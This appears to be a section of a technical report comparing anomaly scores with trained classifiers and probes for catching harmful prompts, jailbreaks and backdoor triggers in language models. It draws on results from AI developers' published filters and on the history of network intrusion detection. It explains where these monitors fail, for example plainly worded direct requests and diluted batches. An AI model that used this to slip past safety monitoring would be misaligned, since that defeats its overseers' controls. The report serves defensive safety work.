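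Min and colleagues tested seven kinds of trigger and two kinds of misbehaviour on four models, making 56 combinations. The triggers nearly always worked without the detector. With it, they worked between 0.7% and 4.2% of the time on average, depending on the model. False positive rates averaged 12.5% to 15.7%. These figures leave out two combinations in which about 77% of the triggered prompts still succeeded. The models in those combinations also misbehaved on clean prompts, so their internal representations of triggered and ordinary prompts were almost alike. Including the two combinations would raise the average success rates to 9.4% for Llama-3-8B and 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B.

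As a control, the same detector scored 100 harmful requests with no trigger or disguise, on models without a backdoor. The last column gives the result for LLMScan, an existing detector that learns from labelled examples and also uses the model's internal computations.

| Model | Harmless prompts flagged | Role-play jailbreaks flagged | Direct requests flagged | AUROC on direct requests | AUROC with labels (LLMScan) |
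|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13% | 92% | 27% | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5% | 100% | 65% | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 100% | 61% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22% | 100% | 92% | 0.94 | 0.98 |

These results for direct requests are much better than those of plain Mahalanobis distance in Ganguly and colleagues' tests, where it ranked direct requests below harmless prompts. The largest model's result comes close to that of the detector with labels, but its 92% comes with false alarms on 22% of harmless prompts, far more than a chat service could tolerate. The detector is also consistently better at recognising the jailbreaks, though Min and colleagues note that the gap between the two methods is widest for direct requests. They take LLMScan's success as proof that all four models contain information about harm and that their own score extracts only part of it. Both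 columns of AUROCs need some caution, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and may differ in style.

As with Mohammad and Bayazıt's trained classifier, jailbreaks showed up in earlier layers than direct requests. Role-play jailbreaks caused their largest disturbances in the first few layers, and direct requests in the middle layers.

Labels helped with hidden triggers too, even triggers of a new kind. On Llama-3-8B, Min and colleagues trained a small classifier on the layer-by-layer numbers for six of the seven kinds of trigger and tested it on the seventh. The classifier missed 5.6% of triggered prompts on average, against 9.4% for the unlabelled score. A company that has downloaded someone else's model usually has no triggered examples to learn from, so the unlabelled score may be its only option. It would still have to collect suitable harmless examples,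 because general instructions did not work as a reference set for email or for questions about code.

### Comparing whole batches

A thousand direct requests may differ from normal traffic as a group even if each one looks ordinary. A two-sample test estimates whether two collections could have come from the same source.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, used such a test to detect people who send a model thousands of queries to train a copy of it. Each query looks like a normal question. The detector turns queries into vectors and compares batches of 1,500 with past harmless traffic. Its statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, is large when queries resemble others in their own batch more than they resemble the past traffic. The threshold comes from comparing harmless batches with one another, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

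| Share of the batch that is attack traffic | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Liu and colleagues also tried an adapted version of Mahalanobis distance. It caught more batches at the 5% level (70.5%) but also flagged 14.2% of harmless batches.

Dilution is the main obstacle to using batches against dangerous requests. If the average harmful prompt scores $\delta$ standard deviations above the average harmless one, and harmful prompts make up a share $\rho$ of a batch of $n$, the batch's average score rises by about

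$$z = \rho\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}$$

standard errors. In the earlier 4,096-dimensional example, $\delta$ was about 0.28. A batch of 1,500 harmful prompts would stand out by nearly 11 standard errors, but a batch in which one prompt in ten is harmful would stand out by only about one. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, reaching three standard errors would take roughly 118 million prompts. Long before that, an exam season or a popular new app would shift harmless traffic by more than the harmful prompts do. Methods that look at the shape of a distribution as well as its average can do better than this, but the same problem limits them.

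*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks. Its test works on a model's activations, needs only a reference set free of attacks, and adapts to whatever differences it finds. On a dataset of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also reports which features of the activations differ, which gives an operator a starting point for investigation. Because the test evaluates a batch as a whole, an alarm does not by itself identify the harmful prompts.

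Those features showed that the attack prompts form two groups. Scaffolded prompts surround a request with role-play or other framing, and direct prompts do not. The two groups lie in nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activations, so a linear detector that has learned only the direction for scaffolded prompts would get almost no information about direct ones. Harmless prompts divide the same way, which suggests that the division reflects how people phrase requests more than whether the requests are dangerous.

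### When the added score is worth its false alarms

In a combined monitor, an anomaly score can catch a harmful conversation that the classifier missed, but only if the conversation is unusual enough. In the invented example, a conversation with a guard score of 0.5 needed a distance above 75 to reach the threshold. Many jailbreaks would be that distant, and an unforeseen harm might be too if its activations were also unusual. A plainly worded harmful request would usually fall short, however new the harm.

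The choice of activations affects how often this works. MOOD's distance score added almost nothing when it used activations from an untuned model, so a developer needs labelled examples of at least some harms to tune the model. The developer can also train a classifier on those labels, so the anomaly score is useful only if it improves on the classifier alone.

Whether adding an anomaly score helps depends on how much unfamiliar but harmless material the service receives. In MOOD, the guard alone reached an average recall of 44.1% when it flagged 2% of familiar safe conversations, about the same as the guard with Mahalanobis distance reached at 1%. An operator could therefore get a similar improvement by loosening the guard's threshold and accepting one more false alarm per hundred familiar safe conversations.

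Suppose a share $s$ of safe traffic is as unfamiliar as the Swahili conversations were, and the guard alone still flags none of it at the looser threshold. The two options then raise equal numbers of false alarms when

$$0.01(1-s) + 0.984s = 0.02(1-s)$$

which gives $s \approx 1\%$. If more than about one safe conversation in a hundred is unfamiliar in this way, loosening the guard's threshold is the cheaper option. Once examples of the new material have joined the reference set and the 98.4% has fallen to 7.6%, the break-even point rises to about 12%. An operator willing to accept more false alarms has a stronger reason to add the distance score, since at a 2% threshold it raised recall to 56.3%. For a chat service with users in a hundred languages, much depends on how quickly its staff can find and check those first 20 examples of each new kind.

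## Experience from running systems: network intrusion detection and AI misuse filters

Computer security teams had to choose between these two kinds of filter decades before chatbots existed. An intrusion detection system watches a computer or network for break-ins. A signature-based system looks for patterns from known attacks, while an anomaly-based system learns what normal use looks like and raises an alarm when activity differs from it.

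### Where the assumption came from

In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed building statistical profiles of normal behaviour from a computer's activity logs and flagging departures from them. She reasoned that breaking into a system involves using it abnormally, so abnormal use could reveal a break-in. Someone with a stolen password, for example, might log in at an odd hour and open files the account's owner never used.

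Denning left open whether a system could tell anomalies caused by intruders from anomalies with other causes, and whether most intrusions would look anomalous at all. In a prompt filter, the Swahili recipe raises the first problem and the email question raises the second.

Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, argued that researchers had since applied Denning's assumption to whole networks without checking it. They cited earlier studies of network traffic. In one computer science department, anomalies came from a flood of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning device, a new communication protocol and a graduate student's project. A later study identified eight kinds of anomaly, only four of which could be attacks. The others included equipment failures and sudden crowds of visitors to a website.

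Attacks could also be too common to look abnormal. On an arbitrarily chosen day, 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 addresses at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Together they made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. A detector trained on that day's traffic could learn to treat scanning as normal, just as a reference set built from chat logs can make a popular jailbreak look ordinary.

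What counts as malicious also depends on local rules. A university may allow file-sharing that a military network forbids, and a detector cannot learn the rule from traffic alone. Gates and Taylor recommended that designers first decide which malicious activities they want to catch, then work out which of their features would look unusual. They wrote a deliberately provocative review and did not test a detector of their own, so their evidence shows that the assumption can fail but not how often.

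### New, or an attack?

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed that few organisations relied on anomaly detection, despite a great deal of published research on it. One reason they gave was a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an operator needs to know. An operator who is alerted to new activity still has to decide whether it is an attack.

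A workstation that sends ten times its usual amount of data overnight could be making a backup, or a thief could be copying its files. The anomaly score is the same either way, so someone has to investigate. A moderator who learns only that a prompt lies 140 units from the reference set also has to investigate, and may need a translator if the prompt is in Swahili. A classifier trained on separate categories of harm can at least indicate which category the prompt may belong to.

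Sommer and Paxson also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding new things. Spam filters work well partly because they learn from both spam and legitimate mail. Sommer and Paxson still thought anomaly detection could be useful, but advised designers to keep its task narrow and to understand the threat before choosing a method.

Practitioners' opinions could be harsher. Security Boulevard's *Network Anomaly Detection Track Record in Real Life?* (2018) gives one writer's long-held impression that no true anomaly-based network detector had ever succeeded commercially or in operation. That impression concerns systems older than today's language models.

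Experience with networks applies only partly to prompts. Many network detectors measure addresses, connection counts and data volumes, which are weak evidence of a person's purpose. A language model's activations represent much of a prompt's meaning, so distances between them could be more informative. Another difference is that scans can look normal because they are so common, whereas a direct harmful request can look normal even if very few people send it.

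### When harmful prompts are rare

Rarity causes a separate problem, which *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces with a medical test. The test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

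In general, if a share $\pi$ of events is harmful, and a filter has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Axelsson considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records are signs of an attack. If a detector catches all 20 and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. He cited research on operators in power stations and factories suggesting that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false.

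When Axelsson compared published results with this standard, the anomaly detectors' false positive rates were at least ten times too high. The best signature-based system in a US military evaluation came close to meeting it, but detection rates in that evaluation fell sharply on previously unknown attacks. Axelsson left open whether anyone could detect new kinds of intrusion without anomaly detection.

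Suppose one in 10,000 prompts to a chatbot is harmful and the filter catches 90% of harmful prompts. The table shows the results for a million prompts in two cases. In the second case, 2% of the harmless prompts are unusual and the filter flags 98% of those, about the rate at which one monitor using Mahalanobis distance flagged harmless Swahili conversations.

| Harmless traffic | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
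|---|---|---|---|
| All familiar, 1% flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 98% familiar, 2% unusual | 90 | 29,397 | 0.3% |

If a service receives a million prompts a day and each flag takes a minute to check, the filter needs about 21 full-time reviewers in the first case and 61 in the second. Nearly all the prompts they read would be harmless. The assumed 90% recall is also optimistic for an anomaly score if most harmful prompts are direct requests. With 20% recall, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct in the second case.

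Classifiers have to meet the same standard. At 90% recall, half of their flags are correct only if they wrongly flag about 0.009% of harmless prompts, or one in 11,000.

### Filters that AI companies describe

Companies have published details of several misuse filters since 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system. Its "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes example questions and answers for each subject, and Anthropic uses these to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

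The training data also include translated and paraphrased versions of the examples. A classifier trained on both harmful and harmless examples in Swahili, for instance, can learn that the language itself does not indicate harm. Sharma and colleagues added harmless questions to reduce false alarms.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the 2026 successor, which starts with a probe. Kramár and colleagues developed a set of probes for Google's Gemini. More recently, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) introduced a probe for a model made by Reflection AI.

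| Filter | Harm covered | Reported flags or refusals | Extra computing | What a flag does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Chemical weapons | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on real traffic | 23.7% | Blocks the prompt or stops the answer |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% of real traffic refused | 3.5% of what the previous generation needed | Sends the exchange to a second classifier, which can lead to a refusal |
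| Google, 2026 | Cyberattacks | 0.7% of short harmless coding prompts flagged in tests | Less than 1/10,000 of the cost of a language-model classifier | Can start a "misuse mitigation", which the paper does not specify |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | Cyberattacks | 0.56% of harmless coding sessions flagged | Output slows by 0.6% with an added processor, or by up to 8% without one | Signals that the system should intervene |

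None of these published designs includes an anomaly score. All four filters learned from labelled examples, and Alfano and colleagues list an OpenAI probe that did too. However, Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details for security reasons. Companies could be using anomaly scores without disclosing it, perhaps to choose conversations for staff to examine.

According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI has also used a topic filter that identifies high-risk subjects such as biology and passes that material to a more compute-intensive classifier. Because the filter selects by subject rather than by strangeness or harm, it can catch a plainly worded dangerous question about biology. It will also catch harmless biology homework, so it needs the second classifier.

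### How to read the false alarm figures

Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system refused, rightly or wrongly. Wrongful refusals cannot exceed that share, so there are at most 500 in every million prompts. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system refused them all, 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes. An anomaly score that blocked 98% of unfamiliar prompts would also refuse about 500 prompts per million if one prompt in 2,000 were unfamiliar.

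Part of the apparent fall from 0.38% to 0.05% has little to do with the new design, because *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports that a newer implementation of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new system's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

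Google's paper gives a fuller breakdown. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model given written instructions for detecting misuse, with the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | |
| Short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short questions about computer security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
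| Long conversations about computer security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Coding prompts with huge amounts of code attached | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Harmful prompts missed** | | |
| Short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| The same kind of request with known jailbreaks added | 2.4% | 8.7% |

The probe flagged security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. Very long prompts full of code caused far fewer false alarms, even though Kramár and colleagues had trained the probe only on much shorter prompts. The probe therefore made most of its mistakes on harmless prompts about the same subject as the attacks.

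The last two rows, however, give reason for caution about trained classifiers. The probe missed more than three times as many short attack requests as jailbreak versions, although the jailbreaks were not in its training data. The jailbreaks' strange wording may have pushed some of them over the threshold. If so, direct requests can be harder to detect than disguised ones, even for a filter trained on harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed almost the same share of each type.

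Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's threshold by weighting each kind of mistake. Flagging an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack, because real attacks are rare. Flagging a harmless security question counted less than half as much as missing an attack. Even so, if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack and the rest were ordinary coding prompts, only about 1.3% of the probe's flags would be correct. The findings informed the filters Google deployed, but these test figures do not measure those filters' performance on real traffic.

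### Written policies and language models

Reflection AI also compared a probe with language models that follow a written policy. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation, each containing a request, an action or an explanation. A language model labelled each piece by answering a fixed series of questions about the company's policy on cyber misuse. Three other language models were given the policy and rated each test passage from 0 to 100 in a single step.

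The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3, but it also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% compared with 7.2%). The two were much closer on whole sessions. The probe caught 94.1% of sessions that contained harm and flagged 5.4% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 92.6% and flagged 5.9%. The probe was mainly better at finding which part of a session was harmful.

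The language models did better on single requests, which most resemble direct harmful requests. Alfano and colleagues used 1,000 harmful requests about attack techniques and 750 harmless security requests. At the stricter of two settings, the model GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% of the harmful requests and flagged two of the harmless ones. The probe caught 67.6% but flagged 15 harmless ones. A chat service would probably prefer GLM's result if running a second language model on every prompt were practical.

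None of these tests is large enough to establish a false positive rate of one in 11,000, the rate at which half of the flags would be correct in the chatbot example. GLM flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but Alfano and colleagues calculate that its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%. That is about 13 times one in 11,000.

Recall on real traffic is even harder to measure, and the companies publish little about it. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and a filter catches 90% of harmful prompts, a random sample of 100,000 prompts will contain about ten harmful ones, and the filter will miss about one. Staff would have to read nearly all 100,000 to find it. Companies instead test filters on collections of known attacks or pay people to try to get past the filters. Anthropic's testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the 2026 system, but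 this does not show what share of ordinary users' direct requests the system misses.

### Blocking, escalating and reviewing accounts

A false alarm does less damage if it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In a trial of Anthropic's 2026 system on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. The system then combined the scores from the probe and the classifier, and refused about one in 110 of those exchanges. The probe could therefore flag far more harmless traffic than would be acceptable if every flag meant a refusal.

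Google found a similar benefit from combining a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone and cost about one fiftieth as much, though the margins of error were wide.

An anomaly score could supplement the probe in such a system, but it would be a poor replacement. The second classifier checks only what the first stage escalates, so if distance alone decided which prompts to escalate, most plainly worded dangerous requests would escape both checks. It would be safer to escalate a prompt if either the probe or the anomaly score flagged it. If 2% of traffic were unusual, this would raise the share of escalated exchanges from 5.5% to about 7.5%. This would take some extra computing, but people who write in unusual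 formats would still get answers unless the second classifier also flagged the exchange.

Human reviewers are slower than an automated filter but can consider context that it lacks. If the chatbot has already answered, review can only prevent further misuse, so it makes more sense for judging accounts than single prompts. Kramár and colleagues mention user-level measures as a complement to their probes but give no figures for them.

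Counting flags by account can reduce the base-rate problem. Suppose each account sends 100 prompts and a reviewer looks at any account with at least five flags. If the filter flags 1% of harmless prompts at random, only about one innocent account in 290 will be reviewed. An account that sends ten harmful prompts will almost certainly be reviewed if the filter has 90% recall.

This works only if the filter's mistakes are spread across users. An anomaly score's mistakes would often fall on the same people, because someone who writes in a rare language or pastes in error logs will probably do so again. At the rate found for Swahili conversations, an innocent Swahili speaker would get about 98 flags in 100 prompts, while someone sending plainly worded harmful requests in English might get hardly any.
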